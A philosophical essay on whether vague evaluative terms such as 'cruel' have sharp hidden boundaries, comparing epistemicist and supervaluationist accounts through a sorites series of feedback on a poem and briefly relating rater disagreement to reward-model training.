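# Whether Vague Evaluative Terms Have Hidden Facts to Be Learned

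## Borderline cases of evaluative terms

Many words people use to judge conduct are vague. "Cruel", "harmful" and "permissible" each clearly apply to some cases and clearly do not apply to others, but competent speakers hesitate or disagree about the cases in between. Philosophers have argued about vagueness since antiquity, mostly using non-evaluative words such as "heap" and "bald". It is less obvious what their theories imply for evaluative words. The question now matters in practice because developers train AI systems on human judgments about what is cruel or harmful.

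Suppose a beginner shows someone a poem, and there are 100 possible versions of the feedback, numbered from gentlest to most savage, each barely harsher than the one before. A hundred raters who know the poem, who wrote it and why read every version and answer yes or no when asked whether it is cruel. Three say yes to version 20, 55 to version 50 and 97 to version 80. The few dissenting votes on versions 20 and 80 might be slips. It is harder to say whether version 50 has a right answer that either 45 or 55 of the raters are missing.

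A borderline case of a term is one to which the term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the other relevant facts. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, compares two questions that people are reluctant to answer: whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", and whether there is intelligent life on other planets in the galaxy. More facts would help with the second question, but people are reluctant to answer the first even when they know how full the glass is. Dorr concludes that this reluctance has nothing to do with ignorance. Other philosophers think that people are still ignorant of one fact, which is where "pretty full" begins. The definition is compatible with both views because it only requires that knowing all the *other* facts would not settle the case.

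Version 50 looks like a borderline case in this sense, though the vote alone does not make it one. A hundred astronomers might split 55 to 45 over whether there is life elsewhere in the galaxy, but that would not make the question vague.

### The sorites paradox

The 100 versions form a sorites series: a series of cases, each barely different from the next, that runs from a clear instance of a term to a clear non-instance (or, as here, the other way round). The name comes from *soros*, the Greek for "heap", and the puzzle usually goes back to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) adds a requirement that is easy to overlook: the ordering must follow a dimension that decides whether the term applies, as height does for "tall". Here the dimension is harshness. Any series of this kind yields an argument:

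1. Version 1 is not cruel.
2. For every version before the last, if it is not cruel, then the next one, which is barely harsher, is not cruel either.
3. So version 2 is not cruel, so version 3 is not cruel, and so on for 99 steps.
4. So version 100 is not cruel.

The conclusion is false, the reasoning is very simple, and nobody wants to give up the first premise, which leaves premise 2 as the one to doubt. The logician George Boolos pointed out a separate reason to distrust this kind of premise in arguments of this form. Premise 2 also entails that if version 1 is not cruel then version 100 is not, and nobody would accept that on its own. But by ordinary logic, if premise 2 is false, then somewhere in the series a version that is not cruel is next to one that is, and perhaps only an adjective separates them. Few people can believe this of "cruel". Speakers who know the word well therefore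 seem obliged to draw a line somewhere in the series, but also forbidden to draw one.

Labeling a middle band, say versions 35 to 65, as neither cruel nor not cruel does not help much, because starting it at 35 rather than 34 seems arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of twilight, which is borderline between day and night but has no clear beginning of its own. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, though several, including Crispin Wright, think it is an illusion.

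### Two kinds of ethical vagueness

Sorites series for moral terms are easy to build. Asgeirsson observes in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* that philosophers mostly use them to show that a term has borderline cases, and then draw further conclusions from that. Dougherty (2013) describes in *Vague Value* two ways an ethical term can come to have borderline cases.

One kind of borderline case involves a threshold. Some morally relevant factor comes in degrees, and the moral verdict changes at some degree, yet no precise degree seems to be the one where it changes. It seems permissible to rescue a friend when that means leaving two or three strangers to die, and impermissible when it means leaving thousands. Dougherty offers saving the friend rather than thirteen strangers as a borderline case of a permissible act. There is a similar threshold in how many cents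 a person must spend on a taxi to keep a promise to be at a restaurant at seven. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, describes a father watching his two-year-old daughter in a city park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is much less clear whether he may look away for 30 seconds, or 31, or 32.

Cluster terms can have borderline cases without involving a scale. Suppose, as Dougherty suggests, that moral responsibility consists in rationality, self-governance and a capacity to act on moral considerations. Someone with all three is plainly a responsible agent. Someone with only two may be a borderline case because she lacks the third, not because she has slightly too little of it.

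These examples depend on moral assumptions that a reader may reject, as Dougherty concedes. Schoenfield mentions that permissibility would not be vague under a form of utilitarianism that requires people always to produce the most pleasure, provided that there is always a precise fact about which act does so. But few people accept that theory, and adopting it would not make "cruel" any more precise.

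"Cruel" probably belongs to both kinds. Arranging the feedback by harshness makes the paradox easy to state, but it is a little misleading because it makes "cruel" look like a pure threshold term. Whether a remark is cruel plausibly depends on how much it hurts, whether the speaker wanted it to hurt, and whether the hurt served any purpose. A devastating note from a teacher who expects it to help has some of these features and lacks others, and a ranking by harshness gives no way to weigh them.

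### Other reasons why raters split

Vagueness is only one explanation of a 55–45 vote. Small changes to the poetry example produce similar votes with quite different causes.

Suppose that some raters take "cruel" to mean "meant to hurt", while others take it to mean "very hurtful", as in "a cruel blow". Whoever wrote version 50 was clumsy and not malicious, so the first group says no and the second says yes. This is ambiguity, and a speaker can resolve it by specifying the sense, without departing from ordinary usage. She cannot settle a borderline case in the same way because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nobody can make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Terminology varies, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity whose rival readings are very close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller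 than 186 cm"), unlike the two senses of "bat". Whichever terminology is used, a question about "cruel" can specify intentions or effects and still leave the threshold open.

Raters who use "cruel" in the same sense can still disagree because they assume different contexts. If they don't know the poet's age, some will picture a nine-year-old and others an adult on a writing course, and the same note may be clearly cruel to the child but clearly fair to the adult. "Large" also depends on context. MacFarlane points out in *Vagueness as Indecision* that an apple might have to be 87 mm across to count as "large for an apple" on one occasion and 84 mm on another. Stating the context removes this kind of disagreement but not the vagueness, since some versions of the note will be borderline cruel even to an adult on a writing course.

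In another variant, the poem is about the poet's dead brother, and only half of the raters know it. Telling the rest would end the disagreement, or at least shrink it. Roy Sorensen calls a borderline case *relative* if a given method cannot settle it, and *absolute* if no method could. A boy may look borderline obese until his mother works out his body mass index. Murder inquiries sometimes stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that twins have different fingerprints. Only absolute borderline cases matter to the question about version 50, but people can easily mistake a relative case for an absolute one and stop looking for an answer too soon.

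Carelessness can also affect answers. A rater near the end of a long shift might read "not without promise" as "without promise" and click yes. Showing her the same version the next day will often reveal the mistake, but a rater who changes her mind about version 50 may have been paying attention both times. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites experiments by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg on whether an elevator counts as a vehicle, in which people disagreed with one another and were also inconsistent in their own answers.

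Moral disagreement is the hardest kind to separate from vagueness. Suppose one rater holds that honest criticism is never cruel if it can make someone a better writer, and another holds that hurting a beginner is cruel whenever a gentler note would have been enough. They agree on the sense of the word, the context and every non-moral fact. They will disagree about version 50 but may well disagree about version 70 too, and neither would readily call the matter borderline.

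That unwillingness gives a partial test. In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty describes Cornelius, a one-year-old cat who is rapidly losing interest in string. Two people discussing whether Cornelius is a kitten will soon agree that he is a borderline case. They are then *failing to agree* that he is a kitten without *disagreeing* about it, since neither holds a view that the other rejects. Some philosophers who believe in moral facts say the same of certain moral disputes. So it would help to know how many of the 100 raters would choose "borderline" if they could, but a yes-or-no form doesn't offer that option. Even if it did, the test would be imperfect. Diana Raffman found that a minority of fluent speakers will draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, so a firm verdict in the middle of a series need not come from a moral conviction.

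A single vote can mix all of this. Suppose 40 of 100 raters find version 50 borderline and, forced to choose yes or no, split 20 to 20. Another 30 have moral views that settle the question for them, 18 for yes and 12 for no. Twenty have different poets in mind: 12 picture a child and say yes, and 8 picture an adult and say no. The last ten misread the note and split evenly. The total is 55 to 45, the same as if all 100 raters had found the version borderline and 55 of them had happened to tick yes. Better instructions and fuller information can remove much of the mixture. The remainder is informed disagreement, which is disagreement among competent raters who share the relevant non-evaluative facts. It can still contain both vagueness and differences of moral outlook.

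### Four answers about version 50

Suppose the remaining hesitation really is vagueness. Philosophers have four main accounts of it. Epistemicists hold that the series has a sharp boundary and version 50 falls on one side of it, but nobody can know which, because a correct belief so close to the boundary would be correct by luck. Williamson (1994) defends this view for heaps in *Vagueness*, and Hawthorne (2022) defends it for moral terms in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*. On the second account, vagueness is semantic indecision. The way people use "cruel" leaves several precise meanings open, and version 50 is cruel on some of them but not on others. Third, Schoenfield argues that anyone who believes in moral facts wholly independent of human thought should locate the vagueness in morality itself, where it would remain even for an all-knowing speaker of a perfect language. On the fourth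 account, MacFarlane's, a rater who hesitates over version 50 has not yet decided where to draw the line, and her hesitation is more like not having made a plan than not knowing a fact. Williams (2016) examines this account for "good", "red" and "large" in *Vagueness as Indecision*.

Some of the raters are missing a right answer only if the first account is correct. That account seems the strangest of them for ordinary words, but people mostly don't care which account is correct for those words. Schoenfield's example is Kidd's Orange Red, an apple whose own breeder could not decide whether it was red. She remarks that the question is unlikely to keep even an apple connoisseur awake. People can lose sleep over whether an act was permissible, even in cases that look borderline. A theory that treats the apple's redness as merely a matter of wording has to explain why the act's permissibility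 does not seem to be.

### How ratings train a reward model

Developers face a version of the same question when they use ratings to build a reward model, which is a model trained on human judgements to score the outputs of an AI system. They pay people to rate a large number of outputs. A neural network then takes in the text of each output and produces a score, which a fixed formula can convert into the probability that a rater would say yes to "is this cruel?". Training gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the gap between these probabilities and people's answers, until the network also predicts well for texts that nobody has rated. The developers can then train a second system, usually a language model, to produce outputs that the reward model scores as unlikely to be cruel. The best prediction for version 50 is 0.55 if the developers enter every vote separately.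 If they keep only the majority verdict, version 50 gets the same "cruel" label as version 80. Some statistical models of ratings assume a single correct answer behind the votes and therefore count the 45 dissenting votes as errors.

MacFarlane describes a similar case of human learning. A new worker at an apple-sorting plant listens as the supervisor calls out "large", "medium" and "small", and soon he can predict her labels. He could already see how big the apples were, and the belt might even have a millimetre grid. Her labels teach him how big an apple has to be to count as large in that plant. A reward model likewise receives the whole text of version 50 along with the votes. An epistemicist would say that the votes are also evidence, however weak near the boundary, of whether the feedback is in fact cruel.

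## Epistemicism: a sharp boundary that nobody can know

According to epistemicists, one of the 100 versions is the first cruel one. If it is version 48, then version 47 is not cruel and version 50 is, so the 55 raters who said yes to version 50 were right, although none of them knew it. In *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (1994), Wright admits that the view looks bizarre but takes it seriously. He says that its defenders must give a reason to believe in the boundary and explain why nobody can find it. Williamson tried to do both in his 1992 paper *Vagueness and Ignorance* and then in his 1994 book. Sorensen had already argued for the boundary in *Blindspots* (1988).

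### The argument from truth

Suppose a rater says that version 50 is cruel. Her statement is true if and only if version 50 is cruel, and false if and only if version 50 is not cruel. Williamson's main argument relies on little more than these two platitudes. A critic who thinks borderline statements lack a truth value will say that hers is neither true nor false. If it is not true, then by the first platitude version 50 is not cruel. If it is not false, then by the second it is not the case that version 50 is not cruel, so the critic has contradicted himself.

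Domosławski's doctoral thesis, *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes* (2022), defends epistemicism and gives the argument in its positive form. Classical logic includes the law of excluded middle, so version 50 either is cruel or is not. If it is, the statement "version 50 is cruel" is true, and if it isn't, the statement is false. The statement is therefore either true or false, which is the principle of bivalence, and the same reasoning applies to each of the 100 versions. Since "cruel" is false of version 1 and true of version 100, there must be a first version of which it is true.

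Wright thinks that a believer in truth-value gaps can avoid this problem. She can hold that "version 50 is cruel" and "it is true that version 50 is cruel" are true in the same cases, but that here the first has no truth value and the second is false. She can then agree that the rater's statement is not true without inferring that version 50 is not cruel, because "version 50 is not cruel" has no truth value either. But this requires "version 50 is cruel" and "it is true that version 50 is cruel" to express different thoughts, and they don't seem to.

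Wright himself would rather not defend truth-value gaps, because he thinks they misdescribe borderline cases. Two competent raters can disagree about version 50 without either being at fault, but a gap would make both of them wrong. He prefers to say that nothing has settled whether version 50 is cruel, which leaves both verdicts open. This does not claim that the statement "version 50 is cruel" is neither true nor false, so he has nothing to retract in response to Williamson's argument.

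To describe borderline cases without gaps, Wright uses the word "definitely". Version 50 is neither definitely cruel nor definitely not cruel, and no definitely cruel version comes immediately after one that is definitely not cruel. Williamson asks what a statement could need, beyond being true, to be *definitely* true. On Wright's first attempt at an answer, version 80 is definitely cruel because anyone who reads it and concludes otherwise must have made some recognisable kind of mistake, such as misreading the note or misunderstanding the word. People can reach opposite conclusions about version 50 without any such mistake.

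Wright points out that epistemicists can accept all of that. They will say that people's ordinary way of judging cruelty does not work on cases as close to the boundary as version 50, so a wrong opinion there need not come from a malfunction. They add only that one of the two opinions is true. So even stubborn, informed disagreement about version 50 is not much evidence for either side.

### What classical logic is worth

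Williamson also argues for epistemicism from the drawbacks of the alternatives. Classical logic is simple and powerful, mathematicians rely on it, and it fits well with theories in other subjects. To keep it, he would adopt epistemicism even if nobody could find a fallacy in the objections. Classical logic then allows a very short solution to the sorites paradox. Premise 2, which says that no step in the series turns feedback that is not cruel into feedback that is, is false because the step from 47 to 48 does. An epistemicist can say that the point where the borderline cases begin is also sharp and unknown, so it causes no special trouble.

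Keeping classical logic and bivalence counts in epistemicism's favor to the extent that rival theories must give them up. Domosławski notes that several philosophers now defend rivals that keep both, and if those rivals succeed, Williamson can no longer claim this advantage for his view alone.

### Sorensen's arguments

Sorensen argues that people who reject the boundary cannot say coherently what they believe instead. They tend to say that some differences are too small to matter, such as a millimetre, which never separates a short man from one who is not short. Sorensen applies the sorites to this claim. If each man in a series were ten thousand millimetres taller than the last, a single step could certainly take us from short to not short. If a step of a given size can do this, it is hard to see why a step one millimetre smaller could not. Repeating this reasoning brings us down to steps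 of one millimetre. Anyone who wants to stop earlier has to accept an exact size at which steps begin to matter, which is another sharp boundary.

Wright thinks the argument can be made even stronger, but that it only works against people who equate vagueness with insensitivity to small differences. Someone can deny that any adjacent pair goes from *definitely* short to *definitely* not short without claiming that a millimetre never matters.

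Another of Sorensen's arguments involves two clones, both short, who grow at exactly the same rate. Clone A starts growing a moment before clone B. Presumably A also becomes tall first, so at some moment A is tall and B is not. B's delay can be as short as we like, which makes their heights at that moment as close as we like, so "tall" has a sharp threshold.

Wright doubts that whoever starts first must finish first. The principle works for a bowl of water that is drying up, because "contains no water" is precise. But "tall" is vaguer than "taller than before", so a very small head start may make no definite difference to when the growing ends. He concedes that this reply depends on his account of "definitely", so the clone example does little to settle the dispute.

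### How usage could fix a boundary

Although nobody ever decided that cruelty begins at version 48, epistemicists think that people's use of the word fixed the boundary. They mean that the boundary could have been elsewhere only if usage had been different, where "usage" includes both when people apply the word and what causes them to apply it. They have no formula for working out the boundary from usage, and their view does not imply, for example, that it lies where the yes votes pass 50 per cent.

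Domosławski compares this to a roulette wheel. We can easily explain why the ball always stops in exactly one of the 37 slots, because someone built the wheel to make that happen. Explaining why it stopped in slot 14 on a particular spin is much harder, and would require the exact forces on the ball, including friction and air resistance. But even a careless push has an exact result. Similarly, if the argument from truth works, we can know that "cruel" has a boundary without knowing how a lot of careless talk led to version 48.

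Williamson also points out that on every theory, usage must help determine what a word applies to. Something about the way people use "cruel" makes it apply to version 80. He suggests that the same thing might make it apply to version 50 too, though people can know that it applies in the first case and not in the second.

But usage may support neither answer. Domosławski invents a meaning for "nice" on which every number above 15 is nice, no number below 13 is, and nothing is said about 13, 14 or 15. Williamson responds by treating truth as primary. A simple sentence is true only if usage makes it true, and if usage favors neither truth nor falsity, the sentence is false. So 14 is not nice, and if usage were exactly balanced over version 50, version 50 would not be cruel.

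Williamson accepts what this implies for deliberately incomplete definitions. Suppose we introduce the word "dommal" by saying only that it applies to all dogs and to nothing that isn't a mammal. Most people would say that we have left open whether a cat is a dommal, but Williamson says that a cat is not one. Wright compares this to a committee that decides to interview Jones, decides not to interview anyone without a PhD, and then adjourns. He doubts that anyone would conclude that Dr Smith will not be shortlisted. The cases differ a little, since the committee will meet again and nobody is going to finish defining "dommal", but it is still awkward for a theory to require definite verdicts about unfinished rules.

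The tie-breaker also has an odd effect on pairs of moral words. "Permissible" and "forbidden" are both simple words. If usage were balanced on whether each applies to some act, the tie-breaker would make the act neither permissible nor forbidden, although people use these words as opposites. An epistemicist could reply that treating the words as opposites is part of usage and prevents a tie on both. She would still have to say which word applies to the act.

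### Knowledge with a margin for error

Williamson starts his explanation of our ignorance with ordinary estimates. Someone looking at a distant tree can know that it is taller than 2 metres and shorter than 200. If she guesses that it is exactly 15 metres tall and happens to be right, she still doesn't know it, because she would have guessed the same if the tree had been slightly shorter. Knowledge requires a margin for error, meaning that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would also be true in all sufficiently similar situations.

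A rater can read every word of version 50, but she can't track exactly what "cruel" means. If some people had used the word slightly more strictly, its boundary would have been slightly higher, and she would not have noticed. Philosophers call it "semantic plasticity" when small changes in how people use a term change what it refers to.

Suppose, then, that the boundary is at version 48 but could easily have been anywhere from version 45 to version 51.

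- Version 44 is not cruel wherever in this range the boundary falls, so people can know that it is not cruel.
- Version 45 is not in fact cruel, but "cruel" would have applied to it if the boundary had been at 45.
- Version 50 is in fact cruel, but "cruel" would not have applied to it if the boundary had been at 51.
- Version 51 is cruel wherever in this range the boundary falls, so people can know that it is cruel.

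Versions 45 to 50 are therefore unknowable, and a rater who gets one of them right has been lucky.

The edges of this band are hard to find for the same reason. Suppose that the margin is always three versions. If the boundary had been at 51, everything up to version 53 would have been unknowable. So people can know that version 51 is cruel, but they cannot know that they know it, which requires version 54. Each further level of knowing that they know requires another three versions, and by the sixteenth level people no longer have the knowledge even for version 1.

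Mario Gómez-Torrente objects that in some clear cases the layers of knowledge never run out. Surely a man with no hair at all is bald, and people can know that they know it as many times over as they like. Williamson replies that the objection only seems compelling if we assume people's minds are completely transparent to them. This seems to me the right diagnosis of the intuition, though it means accepting that something as obvious as version 1 can still have only finitely many layers of knowledge behind it.

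All of this depends on words being plastic enough, which is disputed. Williamson asks us to imagine that "bald" means having fewer than 3,832 hairs, that small changes in usage would leave the boundary there, and that a large enough change would move it straight to 2,832. Then 3,832 and 2,832 would be special in some way that 3,732 is not, and nothing about hair suggests that they are. The boundary more plausibly moves a little whenever usage does. Anna Mahtani concludes the opposite. She argues that loosely used words could have sharp boundaries only if there were natural boundaries for them to pick out, in which case we should expect their boundaries to move in large jumps. Domosławski answers that "pretty close" has no natural boundary, since no distance is more natural than any other, and that the argument from truth applies to it just as well. Moral terms may be different, as Schoenfield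 thinks they are.

### When the same sentence means something else

The example of version 50 has a complication. If the boundary had been at 51, people would have used "cruel" for a slightly different property, which we can call cruelty*. A rater who said "version 50 is cruel" would then have expressed a false belief about cruelty*. But her actual belief, that version 50 is *cruel*, would still have been true, because the note would have been the same and would have hurt just as much. It isn't obvious why the falsity of a different belief should stop her from knowing this one.

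In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson accepts that discussions of safe belief usually keep the proposition fixed and vary the facts, for example by giving Jack more hair. But he thinks there is a reason unrelated to vagueness to vary the meaning as well. Suppose someone irrationally believes a mathematical claim that happens to be true. The claim could not have been false, so her belief is safe if we consider only that claim. Yet she doesn't know it, according to Williamson, because she could easily have come to believe a different, false claim in the same way. So a mistake that someone could easily have made can prevent knowledge even when it is about a different claim.

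The margin has to concern the meanings of words and not just neighbouring cases. An example of Sorensen's, adapted here to the feedback, helps to show why. Everyone can know that version 48 is "either cruel or numbered 48", because it is numbered 48. Version 47 is neither cruel nor numbered 48, so people can know that a vague term applies to one version even when it doesn't apply to the next one down. This problem doesn't arise if we vary the meaning of "cruel" and keep the version fixed, since version 48 is numbered 48 whatever "cruel" means.

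Philosophers broadly sympathetic to epistemicism have raised more difficult problems. Domosławski lists Kearns and Magidor, Sennet and Yli-Vakkuri among those who accept many of its assumptions and look for internal problems.

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri's example is a sentence like "if people use 'cruel' in such-and-such a way, then version 50 is cruel", where "such-and-such" stands for a precise description of how people actually use the word. Since the "if" part is true and, we may suppose, not vague, the whole sentence is borderline if "version 50 is cruel" is. But if the whole sentence is true, it would also have been true under every nearby usage. If usage had been the same, "cruel" would have meant the same and the sentence would still have been true. If usage had been different, the "if" part would have been false, and in classical logic this kind of conditional is true whenever its "if" part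 is false.

Williamson does not defend the claim that this refutes, that every true borderline sentence would have expressed something false in some nearby situation. He keeps the original explanation for simple sentences such as "version 50 is cruel" and hopes to explain complex ones through their parts. He explains why nobody knows the conditional by returning to the idea of a nearby mistake. If usage had been slightly different, someone who believes the conditional would presumably have believed a matching one that described *that* usage, and in some of these situations she would have been wrong. He mentions a possible exception, creatures who are hard-wired to believe the one true conditional and none of the others. Perhaps they would know it, and then perhaps version 50 would not be a borderline case for them.

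Adam Sennet's example is harder to handle by looking at the parts of a sentence. Barney, an omniscient linguist, belongs to a community in which the boundary for "rich" is $40,000. Whenever someone uses the word in a way that would move the boundary, Barney says something that cancels the effect. The boundary could not easily have been anywhere else, so "rich" is not plastic, but Sennet argues that the word is still vague.

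If he is right, plasticity cannot fully explain why people are ignorant in borderline cases. An epistemicist might reply, as in the mathematical example, that a neighbour who calls someone with $40,100 rich would probably, by the same method, have called someone with $39,900 rich, and would have been mistaken. I find this reply fairly natural, but it gives up the idea that borderline ignorance is always distinguished by a possible change in the word's meaning.

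### Wright's demand for an explanation

Wright has objected to the margin for error since 1994, and one of his objections now looks answerable. He argued that people are ignorant of where the boundary isn't as well as where it is. For instance, they can't know that it doesn't fall between versions 49 and 50. He thought Williamson had explained only why nobody could know where it is. But once we take semantic plasticity into account, the explanation covers both. If the boundary is at 48 but could easily have been at 50, a belief that it is not at 50 is too risky to be knowledge.

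His example of garden canes is more troublesome. The canes are lined up in order of length, from just under 5 feet 6 inches to just over 6 feet 6 inches, each a sixteenth of an inch longer than the one before. Someone who can only look at them will not know which is the last one under 6 feet, and the margin for error explains why. But she can still find out, because she knows exactly what "under 6 feet" means and can get a tape measure. So even if people can't find the boundary of "cruel" by reading feedback and reacting to it, we still need to explain why they can't find it some other way.

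Epistemicists can say that people know neither all the facts about usage nor how these facts determine a boundary. This explains why nobody now knows where the boundary is, but not yet why nobody *could* know. Whether a computer with complete records of usage would be better able to find it is a separate question.

A margin for error also doesn't explain why people can't even form a reasonable opinion about the boundary. The possibility of a nearby falsehood threatens knowledge because knowledge has to be true, but a justified belief can be false. Yet nobody seems to have any justification for thinking that cruelty starts at 48 rather than 47. Wright suggests that neighbouring cases don't differ significantly by our ordinary standards of justification. That sounds plausible, and an epistemicist can say it too, but then the margin for error is only part of her explanation.

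Wright's most basic objection is about reference. If "tall" has a sharp boundary, it stands for some exact property, such as being at least a certain height, down to a tiny fraction of an inch. He asks what in our attitudes, our practices or the causes of our use of the word could select this height rather than one very slightly greater. Epistemicists have almost nothing to say in reply, and he calls the result "semantic mysticism". The objection seems even stronger for "cruel". With "tall" we at least know that we are looking for a height. The numbering from 1 to 100 only covers feedback on one poem, but people also apply "cruel" to practical jokes, prison sentences and nicknames, and usage would have to fix a single boundary through all of these.

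Words like "roughly" raise a related difficulty. Someone who has only glanced at a sofa says that it is "about 3 feet" wide to commit herself to less than she would by saying "3 feet". An epistemicist has to say that "about" replaces one exact claim with another, whose limits the speaker doesn't know and can't discover. People can mean things they don't fully understand, as they did when they talked about water long before anyone knew its chemistry. Wright replies that people who talk about water leave room for someone to find out what it is. But when I ask you to stand roughly here, I am not leaving room for anyone to find out where "roughly here" stops.

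The roulette comparison doesn't really answer these objections. A wheel has slots because someone put them there, and Wright is asking whether language has sharp boundaries at all. The reason to think it does is the argument from truth, together with the appeal of classical logic. Wright agrees that if the arguments for sharp boundaries worked, philosophers would have to look for an account of reference that allows for them, but he thinks the arguments fail. Much therefore depends on whether his "open" conception of a borderline case collapses into a truth-value gap. If it does, Williamson's contradiction returns. Otherwise, an unexplained boundary at version 48 is a lot to accept for the sake of a simpler logic.

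### Watson's epistemicism without a dividing line

So far, the cruel versions have been all those from 48 upwards. Watson (2026) defends epistemicism without this assumption in *Vagueness: Two Myths*. He agrees that every borderline statement is true or false and that nobody can know which, but he thinks the true and false cases are scattered through the borderline zone. Version 46 might be cruel, 47 and 48 not, and 49 cruel again, with cruel versions becoming more common as the numbers rise.

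Watson compares the zone to wallpaper printed on an old dot-matrix printer that fades from black to white. The middle looks grey from a distance, but every dot is either black or white. No line on the wall has only black dots to its left and only white dots to its right.

He expects meanings to be like this because they depend on usage, and usage in borderline cases is erratic. He supports this by quoting the philosopher Susanne Bobzien, who draws partly on Raffman's work. Even qualified speakers may apply a word to one item in a series but not to a neighbouring item that fits it slightly better. They may also judge the same item differently a short time later, sometimes even when they know it is the same item.

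This is a useful reminder of how people behave in the middle of a series, but it does not favour Watson over Williamson. Both hold that a rater who calls version 49 cruel on Monday and not cruel on Tuesday has made a mistake on one of those days. (According to MacFarlane, she may have made no mistake and simply changed her plans.) To infer an erratic meaning from erratic judgements, we would also have to assume that the meaning copies the irregularities in usage rather than smoothing them out.

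The scattered view also helps less than it first seems to. With only 100 versions, there is still a first cruel one, and it still differs from its predecessor by perhaps an adjective. Watson accepts that such pairs exist, and his view allows more of them than Williamson's does, since the series may switch back and forth several times. He avoids a point after which every version is cruel, but he has to allow that one version can be cruel while a harsher one, alike in every other way, is not. Wright takes it to be part of what "tall" means that anyone taller than a tall person is also tall, and a similar principle about harshness is tempting.

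He is more convincing about why premise 2 of the sorites seems so obvious. He argues that our experience supports only a general claim that allows exceptions, like "dogs bark". "Feedback that is barely harsher than harmless feedback is harmless" may be true in this sense, even though it fails for a few pairs. Someone who accepts it can't chain 99 steps together, because one of the steps might be an exception. This explanation doesn't require scattered cases, so Williamson could accept it too.

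To explain what makes a particular borderline statement true, Watson also imagines a jury of ideally competent speakers who know the case, the context and the past uses of the word. The statement is false if they agree that it is false, and true otherwise. A jury that stayed split 55 to 45 would therefore make version 50 cruel, whereas on Williamson's rule an exact balance in usage would make it not cruel. Most of the borderline zone also seems to come out cruel, since we would least expect jurors to agree there, and the scatter would appear only near the bottom of the zone.

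The rule needs a restriction too. Suppose the same jury considers the statement that version 50 is *not* cruel and splits 45 to 55. It has not agreed that this statement is false, so under the rule the statement is also true, and version 50 is both cruel and not cruel. Watson could avoid this by applying the rule only to simple, unnegated sentences, as Williamson does with his own rule. But Watson would then need to explain why a divided jury should count in favour of "cruel" and not against it.

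## Semantic indecision: usage leaves the boundary unset

Wright asked what could pick out one exact boundary for "cruel" when so many fit the way people talk. Philosophers who explain vagueness as semantic indecision answer that nothing does. The way people use the word settles that version 80 is cruel and version 20 is not, but nobody ever had to choose between a boundary at 47 and one at 48. López de Sa (2007), in *On the Semantic Indecision of Vague Singular Terms*, quotes David Lewis's example of the Australian outback. Lewis holds that there are many regions with slightly different edges, rather than a single region with a fuzzy edge, and that "nobody has been fool enough to try to enforce a choice" among them.

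*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. Fine too uses the invented word "nice", whose rules do not cover 14. Williamson's tie-breaker would make 14 not nice, but Fine thinks the word lacks enough meaning to decide, and that people could add the missing meaning without changing what the word already means.

If he is right, neither side of the 55–45 vote has missed a fact about version 50, and the raters' reluctance to answer needs another explanation. Dorr offers one by imagining creatures who hoot or yelp when they come across fruit trees. One that finds a tree with 65 fruit may have a reason to stay silent that has nothing to do with ignorance. Similarly, someone looking at Dorr's two-thirds-full glass may not want to tell a person who can't see it that it is, or isn't, "pretty full", presumably because either answer could mislead.

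### Truth on every admissible boundary

A precisification is an admissible way of making a vague term precise. To be admissible, it has to agree with usage about the clear cases and preserve the connections that speakers take for granted, such as that feedback harsher than cruel feedback is also cruel. (Watson gave up this connection when he scattered the cruel versions through the borderline zone.) Suppose that usage allows "cruel" to begin at any version from 45 to 51. An epistemicist holds that one of these seven boundaries is the real one, while Fine holds that each is an admissible way to complete a meaning that usage left incomplete.

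Fine calls a sentence true if it is true on every complete precisification and false if it is false on every one. If the precisifications disagree, the sentence is neither true nor false. Philosophers call this method supervaluation, and they call truth on every precisification "super-truth". It gives these results for the feedback:

| Sentence | Boundaries that make it true | Boundaries that make it false | Result |
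|---|---|---|---|
| Version 80 is cruel | all seven | none | true |
| Version 50 is cruel | 45 to 50 | 51 | neither |
| Version 50 is cruel or it is not | all seven | none | true |
| If version 49 is cruel, version 50 is | all seven | none | true |
| Version 49 is cruel and version 50 is not | none | all seven | false |
| Version 48 is the first cruel one | 48 | the other six | neither |
| Some version is the first cruel one | all seven | none | true |

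Version 50 counts as cruel on six of the seven boundaries. Under this method, a sentence that is true on six boundaries is neither true nor false, just like a sentence that is true on one.

The fifth row shows why Fine looks at whole precisifications instead of working out the truth of a sentence from its parts. Versions 49 and 50 are both borderline, but "49 is cruel and 50 is not" is plainly false because 50 is harsher. Fine's example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false because nothing is both. If the blob is also borderline small, "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite. So joining two indefinite sentences with "and" can produce either a false sentence or an indefinite one. Fine calls these logical relations among borderline sentences "penumbral connections".

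They also help with pairs of opposed moral words. Williamson's tie-breaker could make some acts neither permissible nor forbidden. On Fine's approach, any admissible way of sharpening "permissible" sharpens "forbidden" to match. It is then true that a borderline act is either permissible or forbidden but not both, although usage has not settled which.

All the theorems of classical logic survive, since they hold on every precisification. Keefe (2000) defends a form of the theory on which vague words have no sharp boundaries and standard logic needs almost no revision. The exceptions involve the word "definitely". Suppose "definitely cruel" means cruel on every admissible boundary. If "version 50 is cruel" were true on all seven boundaries, "version 50 is definitely cruel" would be true as well, so people may infer the second from the first. But they may not reason backwards from "version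 50 is not definitely cruel" to "version 50 is not cruel". If the boundary is at 48, version 50 is cruel, but it is not definitely cruel, because 51 is also an admissible boundary.

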